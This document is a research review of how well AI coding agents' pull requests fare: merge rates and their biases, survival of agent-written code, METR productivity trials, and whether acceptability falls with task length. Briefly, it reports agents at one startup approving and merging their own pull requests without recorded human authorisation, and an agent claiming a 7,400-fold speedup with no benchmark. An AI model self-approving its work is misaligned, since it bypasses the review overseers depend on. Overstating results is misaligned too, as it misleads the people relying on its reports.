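Most of this research uses AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened in 116,211 repositories up to 1 August 2025. OpenAI's Codex accounts for 87% of them. GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Anthropic's Claude Code account for the rest. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, also describe a smaller subset with fuller records, which covers 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars. (GitHub users star projects they like, so stars are a rough measure of popularity.)

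AIDev identifies pull requests written by agents from the traces the agents leave. When Codex, Copilot or Cursor creates a branch (a separate copy of the code for work in progress), the branch's name starts with the agent's name. Devin opens pull requests from its own account, and Claude Code adds a line to the description crediting Claude as a co-author. If a developer deletes that line or renames the branch, the pull request looks human-written.

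*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, compared agents with people in projects that had at least 500 stars. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) used a later version of the dataset, with 71,677 pull requests and a sixth agent, Google's Jules.

| Author | Merged, to June 2025 | Neither merged nor rejected by then | Merged, to October 2025 |
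|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8% | 7.1% | not given |
| Codex | 65.3% | 13.4% | 82.9% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 14.8% | 65.4% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 27.1% | 52.4% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.7% | 55.1% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 29.7% | 50.8% |
| Jules | not given | not given | 58.1% |

All five rates rose between the two versions, but this doesn't show that the agents improved. The later sample comes from a different set of projects, and maintainers had more time to decide on many of the pull requests that were still open in June.

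The gap between agents' and humans' merge rates also depends on which pull requests are counted. In the June data, projects had merged 53% of all agent pull requests, 24 points below the human rate. If only closed pull requests are counted, the rates are 61% for agents and 83% for humans. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) also counts only closed pull requests and reports 76.8% for agents and 82.8% for humans, a gap of six points.

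Most of the six-point gap probably comes from comparing agents in less popular projects with people in more popular ones. The human pull requests in AIDev come from projects with at least 500 stars, but the agents' fuller records start at 100 stars. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) applied the 500-star limit to the agents as well, and its counts give a merge rate of 61% for the agents' closed pull requests.

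### Merges within minutes

*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared only pull requests meant to make a program faster, 324 by agents and 83 by people, all from AIDev. Projects merged 57% of the agents' pull requests and 65% of the human ones. With so few human pull requests, the eight-point difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points in the agents' favor to 20 points in the humans' favor. The study also used different popularity limits for the two groups' projects, which may have made the agents look better than they would have in the same projects as the humans.

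The difference in merge time is much clearer. The median was 0.03 hours (less than two minutes) for the agents' changes and 2.65 hours for the human ones. A reviewer can read a short change in two minutes, but would rarely have time to measure whether it makes the program faster. Of the agents' pull requests, 45.7% described any check of the speedup, compared with 63.6% of the human ones, and the agents' checks were more often arguments from reading the code than benchmark results. In one description, an agent claimed a 7,400-fold speedup but included no benchmark code.

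Fast merges are common for other kinds of work too. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in AIDev's smaller subset had merged within six minutes. The median time to merge was 2.2 hours for those that had received a review or comment. In the same repositories, merges within two minutes and with no recorded review or comment were about three times as common for agents as for people. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) found a similar difference in 391 mostly small Java projects, where the median time to merge was 0.6 hours for agent-supported changes and 9.7 hours for human ones.

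A two-minute merge means that almost no review took place after the pull request opened, but someone may have read the code earlier. A developer who uses Codex normally starts the task, looks at the result and then opens the pull request, so they may have already decided to merge it. Copilot opens its pull request first and writes the code afterward. In Li and colleagues' June data, accepted pull requests took a median of 0.3 hours for Codex and 17.2 hours for Copilot. Part of that difference may be because Copilot's time includes writing the code.

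Li and colleagues found no recorded review for 58.2% of agent pull requests and an even higher share of human ones, 75.3%. A trusted maintainer can often merge a small change without asking anyone. Still, the lack of independent judgment in so many merges matters for calibration. METR's maintainers examined code that someone else had submitted, whereas many merges on GitHub show only that the person who asked for the code was satisfied with it.

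### Which way the biases push

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at various tasks, and 30 of them are good enough to merge as written. One developer opens a pull request for every attempt and merges those 30, for a merge rate of 30%. Another developer reads the attempts first, throws away 55, and opens pull requests for the 30 good ones and 15 that nearly work. She fixes ten of those 15 by hand and merges 40 of her 45 pull requests, for a merge rate of 89%, although the agent did equally well for both developers.

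Discarding bad attempts before anyone else sees them raises the merge rate, probably by more for some agents than for others. Codex's rate may be high partly because developers check its work before opening a pull request, while Copilot's rate includes unfinished drafts. Most of Copilot's pull requests credit a co-author. Yu and colleagues found that projects merged only 13.2% of those that don't, which are mostly drafts with a single commit (a saved set of edits).

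People also choose which tasks to give an agent, and choosing easier ones can raise its merge rate. In the June data, 21.3% of Codex's pull requests were for documentation, compared with 7.8% of human ones. Projects accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 76.5% of people's. They accepted new features and bug fixes from the agents less often than from people.

Many developers run an agent on a project they own and merge the result themselves. This raises the merge rate too, because the owner has already decided that the change is worth having and doesn't have to convince anyone else. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compared 64 features of 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors of merging, for both agents and people. Even an approval may not have come from a person. *Who Approved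 This?* (2026), a study of one financial technology startup, found that agents had themselves issued commands to approve and merge pull requests, and that the logs did not record who had decided that the agents should do this.

Human edits raise the merge rate further, because the merged code may differ from what the agent wrote. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) inspected 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. In 67.1%, all the substantive code came from the agent. Another 21.8% mixed substantive code from the agent and a person, 6.2% contained only human code, and the history of the rest was unclear. In Yu and colleagues' data, projects merged 67.6% of agent pull requests. If the same shares applied there, about 45% of all agent pull requests would have been merged without substantive human code. This estimate is rough because the two samples cover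 different projects and some of the human edits may have been optional.

Some pull requests are rejected for reasons that have little to do with the code, which lowers the merge rate. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) examined rejected agent pull requests and found that reviewers had often stopped responding or that someone had already submitted the same change. Failed builds and tests were another common cause. Some studies also count undecided pull requests as unmerged, which lowers the rate further, especially for agents whose work is recent.

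Differences in task size can bias the comparison between agent and human merge rates in either direction. Projects merge larger changes less often, but findings differ on whether agents or humans make larger changes. Milanese and colleagues found a median of 93 changed lines for agent-supported pull requests and 52 for human ones, while *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* found that agents' changes were smaller overall.

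The choice of projects can matter even more. Russo found that differences between repositories explain about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests take to close, even after controlling for the agent, the size of the change and the project's visible characteristics. Rejection rates also varied more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for people's. An agent that people use mostly on their own small projects may therefore have a higher merge rate than a better agent used mostly on projects that are strict about what they merge.

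Pooling agents can reverse a result. Across all the agents in Yu and colleagues' data, projects merged 55.6% of pull requests that credited a co-author and 77.5% of those that didn't. But Codex supplied half the pull requests, had by far the highest merge rate and almost never credited a co-author. Without Codex, pull requests that credited a co-author had a merge rate 23.7 percentage points higher than the others. Leaving out Codex also lowers the overall merge rate from 67.6% to about 53%.

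AI-written code without a marker ends up in the human group. This usually makes agents and people look more alike than they are, because both groups contain AI-written code. The effect on the agents' measured merge rate is unknown. If developers tend to remove the markers from work they have checked carefully, the pull requests still recognizable as AI-written will be worse than average, and the measured rate will be too low.

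These biases make it misleading to compare a merge rate with a test pass rate. A pass rate covers every attempt at a fixed list of tasks, while a merge rate covers only the attempts that people chose to submit. Li and colleagues made this comparison in 2025, when the best systems scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, and called the disparity significant. The same reasoning would imply that the benchmark overrates people, because human fixes score 100% on it by construction but projects merged only 76.8% of human pull requests. If developers submitted only the agents' good work, merge rates could also be higher than pass rates, but this would not show that the tests were too strict.

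Comparisons that hold more of these factors fixed are more informative. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that Watanabe and colleagues compared Claude Code's pull requests with human ones from the same developers and projects, and that the projects merged Claude Code's less often. This design removes much of the effect of project and submitter, so the result is reasonable evidence that Claude Code's changes were less acceptable than human ones. It doesn't show how many changes passed the tests but were not good enough to merge. Merge rates also vary widely between samples. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) reports that projects eventually merged over 80% of Claude Code's pull requests in Watanabe and colleagues' sample, compared with 52.5% and 65.4% in the two versions of AIDev.

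### What happens to the code after merging

If projects merge agents' code without much review, any faults in it should lead to repairs later. Several studies have therefore followed merged code to see how soon someone changes it, and why.

*Will It Survive?*, which first appeared in January 2026, covers 1,470 agent and 1,332 human pull requests from 215 projects. For each line of source code these pull requests added, Rahman and colleagues looked for the first later commit that changed or deleted it, up to the end of 2025. They then compared agent and human code within each project using a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which agents' lines are changed or deleted relative to the rate for human lines. A ratio below 1 means agents' lines last longer.

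By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones. The hazard ratio for agents' code relative to human code was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). The two did not differ in the first two weeks, so the study found no sign that people merge agents' code and then quickly throw it away.

This result gives every pull request equal weight so that a few huge ones don't dominate. The researchers illustrate the problem with an example in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, while 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but only 1% if every pull request does. When the researchers weighted every line equally in the real data, the ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant.

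In July, Xia and Miller reported a less favorable result. They tracked lines of code written by agents and people in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and classified each later change by its purpose. Overall, the agents' lines changed about as often as the human ones (hazard ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But the agents' lines received corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, at 1.49 times the human rate (confidence interval 1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones. An automatic scanner also found that the agents' commits introduced 1.5 times as many serious security warnings per line as the human commits.

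Xia and Miller also found that for each extra ten percentage points of pull requests a project merged without review, later commits changed the agents' lines about 6% more often relative to human ones. This fits the idea that reviewers catch faults that would otherwise need fixing later. But the link was only just statistically significant, and the six project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also differ in ways the study did not measure.

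Other studies also disagree. One team followed code for up to three weeks and found that human lines lasted longer than those of every agent it examined. Another followed code for 90 days and found that code from Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor needed fewer follow-up changes than human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, November 2026) tested how much such differences depend on the method. It reanalyzed the lines from the same researchers' January study in 88 ways, varying nine choices such as how to follow a line when it moves, whether renaming a variable counts as a change, and whether to compare code within projects or across them.

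Code from the agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code, and the choices changed the size of that difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, the result depended on the choices. When the analysis treated every line as independent evidence, Devin's code appeared to change sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But lines in one project often change together, in a single commit. When the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 comparisons still showed a difference, no more than they got after shuffling the labels at random. Comparisons within projects showed no difference.

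Rahman and colleagues also applied the methods of five published studies to their data, and each result changed when they altered a single choice. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant overall difference within projects. Whether agents' code needed more corrective changes depended on how they classified the purpose of each commit. Sorting commits by keywords is particularly unreliable. In the January study, a loose search for "auth" was meant to find security work but also matched the "Co-authored-by" lines that agents add. This made preventive work look much more common in commits that changed agents' code. Xia and Miller combined rules with a language model, and the resulting labels closely matched one author's on 100 commits. Their finding is therefore more credible than one based on keywords alone, but it still needs to be confirmed with other classifiers.

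Even a settled result would not give us an acceptance rate. Code may survive because it is good, because nobody uses it or because nobody has found its bugs. All of these studies also leave out the changes that projects rejected. Many of the faults METR's maintainers objected to, such as verbose code, may never lead to a repair. In Xia and Miller's data, commits that only fixed style or formatting changed agent-written lines about half as often as human-written lines. That could mean the agents' formatting was good, or that nobody bothered to correct it.

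### What a usable calibration would need

Researchers cannot make the missing comparison from existing records. AIDev's smaller subset has 33,596 pull requests but only 4,923 links between pull requests and issues, so most of the pull requests have no written task that researchers could give to a person or another agent. The dataset also does not record attempts that developers discarded.

A better study would start with a list of open issues, chosen by maintainers before any agent had tried them. Several agents and some outside programmers would attempt every issue. Every attempt would count, including those that ended without code, and nobody would edit the work before its first review. The maintainers would judge each change without knowing who wrote it or whether it had passed the tests. The human changes would also be first attempts, unlike those in METR's blind review. After the first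 decision, agents and people could revise their work, and the researchers would record the extra time this took everyone, including the maintainers.

The study would also need to measure how long each task takes a human, so that researchers could calculate horizons from both the tests and the maintainers' decisions. Some tasks should take a human less than five minutes, to help show whether maintainers accept the same share of passing changes whatever the task's length.

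Such a study would be large but feasible. To estimate the accepted share to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 96 passing changes in each range of task lengths. An agent that passes the tests half the time would have to make about 190 attempts per range, or nearly 770 across four ranges. At 20 minutes per review, the maintainers would spend about 260 hours on each agent.

The tasks should come from many projects, because decisions within one project tend to be similar. If those decisions were as similar as the waiting times in Russo's study, ten changes from one project would provide about as much information as two changes from different projects. A study with ten changes per project would then need more than four times as many attempts to reach the same precision as a study with one change per project.

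## Productivity trials and output data

Productivity trials compare how long developers take to finish a task with and without AI, so they include the time people spend getting an agent's change ready to merge. In METR's first trial, experienced open-source developers took about a fifth longer when they could use AI, even though many of their tasks were about as long as the leading models' one-hour horizons. This puzzling result led to much of the debate over test-based scoring, and the trial prompted METR's August 2025 review of agents' code.

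### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

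Each developer listed real issues they wanted to resolve, splitting larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each issue would take them with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each, and reported their own working time, including any changes they made after another developer's review.

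The developers defined each issue before the coin flip, so they could not make AI look better by splitting the same work into more pieces. Trials that count output don't have this protection. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company experiments covering 4,867 developers and found that an AI autocomplete tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, but that count can also rise when tasks get smaller.

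Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F

Here T is the time an issue took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of how long the issue would take without AI. Including F adjusts for difficulty, which mattered because the issues with AI allowed were, by chance, slightly harder. The average times differed by 34%, but the adjusted slowdown was 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

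AI slowed the developers down, though they had forecast that it would cut their time by 24% and still believed after the trial that it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. For the same set of issues, screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25% and the developers' reported times gave 24%, so errors in their timekeeping don't explain the result.

### Why an hour-long horizon did not guarantee a speedup

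A task horizon is based on the share of tasks an agent completes alone. The trial measures uplift, which is the change in a person's working time when the agent helps. In a simple model, the two can move in different directions.

Suppose a developer gives every task to an agent first. Prompting it, waiting and reading the result take c minutes. With probability p the result is worth keeping and needs r minutes of repair. Otherwise the developer starts again and takes the full H minutes. The expected time is

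c + p·r + (1 − p)·H

so the agent saves time only if c is less than p(H − r). METR's August 2025 review supplies rough values for the rest: a pass rate (p) of 38%, an average developer time (H) of 78 minutes and an average repair time (r) of 26 minutes. With those numbers, the agent saves time only if prompting, waiting and reading take less than 20 minutes. If they take 35 minutes, the task takes 93 minutes instead of 78, which is a slowdown of 19%.

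If the other values stay the same, a newcomer who would need 234 minutes alone finishes in 190 minutes with the same agent, a saving of 19%. The agent's success rate is 38% in both cases.

An agent can also help with a task it could not finish. One developer in the trial was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at steps such as a commit) for the first time and thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor that the project already had a helper function for testing. Autonomous benchmarks measure neither this kind of help nor the time a person would spend supervising the agent. The slowdown therefore does not refute the one-hour horizon, and a company cannot tell from a 12-hour horizon how much faster its engineers will work.

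### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. Their subgroup comparisons are small and exploratory, so the shares of the slowdown given here are rough.

Repairing the agent's output could account for more than half of the slowdown. In the example above, removing the repair time reduces the slowdown from 19% to 7%. The screen recordings suggest a similar figure. With AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and removing that time would reduce a 19% slowdown to about 8%. This estimate of the effect of repair is probably too high, since developers would need to read even perfect code. In both calculations, developers would have worked at close to their normal speed if the code had needed no repair, but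 they would still have fallen far short of the time saving they had forecast.

Developers also lost time on output they never used. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before undoing all the changes and writing the code himself. The project's reviewers had to request little of the repair work. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes when they could use AI and 9 minutes when they could not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

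A second explanation is that these developers knew their code far better than METR's benchmark testers know the code they work on. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence for this. The slowdown was larger on issues where developers rated themselves close to expert and on those they could complete without looking anything up. The example of the newcomer suggests that familiarity could explain the whole slowdown, or even turn a speedup into a slowdown, but nobody tested this by giving newcomers the same issues.

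Developers' familiarity with the code might also mean that the issues were much harder for an agent than their completion times suggest. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's issues, so an issue that takes a maintainer 78 minutes could count as 6.5 to 23 hours on the benchmark's scale. A model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.58 should pass only 7% to 17% of such tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate was higher, at 38%. The choice of quicker issues probably helped, but the core programming does not seem to have been far beyond the model. Familiarity more likely mattered because it made the developers fast, which left little time for the agent to save them.

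The effects of the projects' size and high standards are harder to assess because all the projects were mature and demanding, so the trial had no less demanding ones for comparison. Developers said that AI did worse in large files and complex code, sometimes editing unrelated parts, and that it lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line keeps old data working. Some of the time spent on repair was also spent meeting the projects' standards, so adding the two shares would count that time twice.

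Unfamiliar tools probably explain little of the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the rest. Leaving out each developer's first eight issues with AI made no clear difference. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still slowed by 24%. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked roughly 25% faster with AI. But a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, later told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Including him brings the average speedup for experienced users to about zero. Two developers are too few to show whether several months of practice would help.

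The developers were free to stop using AI, so if it slowed them down, they must have misjudged its value or wanted something other than speed. Their forecasts suggest they misjudged it. Some also said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant was struck by how much more capable models had become since he took part in the trial in February 2025. Most of the trial's issues date from February and March, before Claude Opus 4 was released.

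### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it the following February. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects that included smaller and less mature ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
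| Returning developers in the second trial (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers in the second trial (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimates moved toward a speedup, but both new intervals are consistent with no effect. If demanding projects had been the main cause of the original slowdown, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones. They appear to have gained less, though the intervals overlap and the groups differ in other ways.

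METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to do half their work without AI. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

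These choices remove the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks developers submit and 50% on those they hold back. If the held-back tasks take a third of their working time, AI saves 19% overall. METR therefore thinks the raw estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup.

Other problems affect the tasks that remained in the trial. Some developers ran an agent on one task while working on another and found it hard to say how long either had taken. Some were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks he had to do without it. Others wrote different amounts of documentation or tests with AI than without it, so the finished work was not always equivalent.

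METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes slightly further, saying the data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. That is a reasonable reading of the direction of the change, but the trial does not support a specific estimate of its size.

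### Transcripts and self-reports

As a cheaper alternative, METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model used a summary of each session to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the work. METR compared this estimate with the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven staff members.

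The study treats these figures as soft upper bounds on each person's productivity gain. People use Claude Code for tasks where they expect it to work, and they do some of those tasks only because AI makes them quick. In a sample of eight pull requests by one person, about half the estimated time went to work they would otherwise have skipped. People also spend part of the day on other things. Someone who is four times as fast during four hours of coding, but no faster during four hours of meetings, gets only 2.5 times as much done.

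The grading was also lenient. The model usually counted work as successful if the user moved on without complaint, so code with unnoticed faults added to the estimated time savings. The model's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates, and more often too long than too short.

The staff member with the largest time savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. A trial that times issues one after another could miss the gains from running agents in parallel, though some of the extra tasks done this way may have little value. Epoch AI used a similar method on OpenAI's public Codex repository and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor merged work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI.

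Surveys give figures near the lower end of the transcript study's range. METR's *Featured Research* page describes a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The full results (METR, 2026) include estimates of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Developers in that trial thought AI had reduced the time they took by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. If the survey's respondents overestimated their gains by the same factor, a reported doubling would be a gain of about a third. The survey asked about value and the trial measured speed, so this is only a rough guide to how wrong self-reports can be.

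### Twice as many pull requests at one company

Company records avoid self-reports, but they count output instead of timing fixed tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to merge twice as many pull requests per month within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

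The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that growth might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, relative to coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a 46% gain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

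The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting up their work. The gains followed each person's adoption of AI rather than the date of the announcement. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The company is an unusually favorable case because it did not limit AI spending. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them.

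Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is not statistically significant. This supports the idea that mature code limits what AI can add, although the newer repositories also use more modern technology.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. These rates are weak evidence that quality held up, though, because the review changed too.

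The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to about 21%. Combined with the growth in output, those shares imply that each developer had about eight pull requests a month with written comments before the surge and about nine after it. Almost all the added work was merged with either a human approval without written comments or no human review. A merge at this company in 2026 was therefore much weaker evidence of a maintainer's judgment than a merge in 2024.

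Bug-fix pull requests per developer also grew faster than those for new features, by 2.6 times compared with 2.1. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix soon after merging an AI-written change, though they could link the two only by author and repository.

### From commits to releases

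Even good code adds little until someone reviews, merges and releases it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through these stages. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before AI use was so widespread. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work on their own.

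| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work at each stage. In their model, AI output and human effort combine with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage that gives equal weight to code X and human effort E, this corresponds to

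Y = (½X⁻³ + ½E⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises the stage's output Y by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are just an example, but some limit exists for any weights as long as the stage still needs people.

The study was not randomized, and it counted releases, which can contain two new features or twenty, so the count may miss some of the growth in shipped software. Data from four app marketplaces suggest that any growth it missed has not yet brought users a large benefit. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether people need longer to find them.

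Productivity estimates based on code counts depend heavily on assumptions about these later stages. Kwa (2026) argues that an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies that coding agents have more than doubled its researchers' output. But he assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

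## Whether the gap grows with task length

Most of the changes that METR's maintainers reviewed in March 2026 were small fixes that take a person less than an hour. Forecasts of automated software work concern tasks that take days or months, so they depend on whether acceptance rates for small fixes also hold for large projects. People who say that the gap between test scores and acceptable work is growing may mean any of three things:

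- For a given model, maintainers accept a smaller share of the test-passing changes on long tasks than on short ones.
- On the same tasks, the gap between the test score and the acceptance rate is wider for newer models.
- The horizon for acceptable work takes longer to double than the test-based horizon.

Slower doubling matters most to forecasters because it delays distant dates more than near ones. The other two claims don't imply it. Acceptance can fall with task length while the two horizons keep a fixed ratio and so double at the same rate. The gap in percentage points also widens as test scores rise, even if maintainers always accept the same share of passing changes.

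### Faults that happen once and faults that add up

The argument for a constant discount starts with the kinds of fault METR's reviewers found. An agent that doesn't know a project requires documentation will leave it out of both a 20-minute fix and a two-week feature, and one extra line of instructions might correct both. Several such simple faults can together make the acceptance rate very low. If an agent meets each of five unrelated requirements 80% of the time, only about a third of its changes meet all five. In METR's August 2025 review, nine of the 15 changes had at least four of the five problems on the reviewers' list, and three had all five.

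METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the faults that its March study found. However, the prompts in Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark already include each project's rules, and the best model in June 2026 still scored only about half. The previous August, METR had seen agents make decent but incomplete progress on goals that tests don't measure. It suggested that agents might be improving on these goals as fast as on core functions, but from a lower starting point. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on messy and tidy tasks, which fits this view, though their study scored all of those tasks automatically.

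The gap might grow with task length because longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake serious enough that a maintainer would reject the change. An agent that does a week's worth of work on a payment system has to decide where to store the data, how the parts connect and what happens when a payment fails halfway, and one bad decision can be enough for a rejection.

A simple formula covers both kinds of fault:

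a(t) = s × q^t

Here a(t) is the share of passing changes that maintainers accept on tasks of t hours, s is the chance that a change has no one-off fault, and q is the chance that an hour of work contains no blocking fault. The values in the table are only examples.

| Human time | One-off faults only (s = 0.6) | Accumulating faults only (q = 0.9) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 90% | 54% |
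| 8 hours | 60% | 43% | 26% |
| 40 hours | 60% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The formula assumes that the agent never goes back to repair a fault. An agent that rereads its work should do better than the formula predicts, but one that builds a week of code on an early mistake may do worse. Hours of human time may also be a poor measure of how many chances the agent has to introduce a fault, since a programmer can spend two days looking for a bug and then fix it by changing one line.

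Whether accumulating faults make the acceptable horizon double more slowly depends on how the fault rate changes from one model to the next. The table below combines the accumulating-fault formula with METR's success curve, using the shared slope of 0.58. It compares a fault rate that stays constant with one that halves each time the test-based horizon doubles.

| Test-based horizon | Acceptable horizon, fault rate fixed | Acceptable horizon, fault rate halves with each doubling |
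|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 12 hours | 3.6 hours | 9.7 hours |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 6.0 hours | 135 hours |

If the fault rate stays fixed, the acceptable horizon can never exceed 6.6 hours, however good models become at passing tests. If the rate falls in proportion as the test-based horizon grows, the discount stays at about a fifth, even though maintainers still accept fewer of any one model's longer changes. In the month-long case, the chance that an hour of work contains no blocking fault would have to rise from 90% to 99.94%.

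The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the faults that tests miss are disappearing as fast as the faults that tests catch. Training with automatic checks is a reason to expect the faults that tests miss to disappear more slowly, unless model judges become reliable enough to supplement the checks.

### Reviews of small and large changes

METR's two review studies seem to show that reviewers accept a smaller share of test-passing changes on larger tasks. The human fixes in the August sample changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in March. Reviewers accepted none of the four August changes that had passed the tests, while maintainers accepted about 40% of such changes in March, or 58% after the adjustment for noise.

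Four changes are very weak evidence, though, and METR says the studies are not strictly comparable. They used different models, reviewers and criteria, as well as changes of different sizes.

Only the August reviewers counted missing tests as a fault, but that alone does not explain the result. Each of the four changes had at least three of the five problems, so at least two would remain if missing tests were ignored. Some of those were documentation or formatting problems, which are one-off faults that an agent might commit on a task of any length. The difference in task size is also smaller in human time than in lines of code. The August issues took their developers 1.3 hours on average, and many of the 500 lines were probably tests and documentation.

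METR may already have the data for a better comparison. For each change in March, the maintainers estimated how long they would need to write a proper version from scratch. Comparing these estimates with the decisions on the 265 passing changes would show whether acceptance fell with task length, at least among fairly short tasks. METR's write-up does not include that comparison.

When FrontierCode moved to larger tasks in version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell by nine points and the weaker Kimi K3's fell by 26, so better models may lose less as tasks grow. But version 2.0 also has more blocking criteria, so the difference can't be attributed to task size alone.

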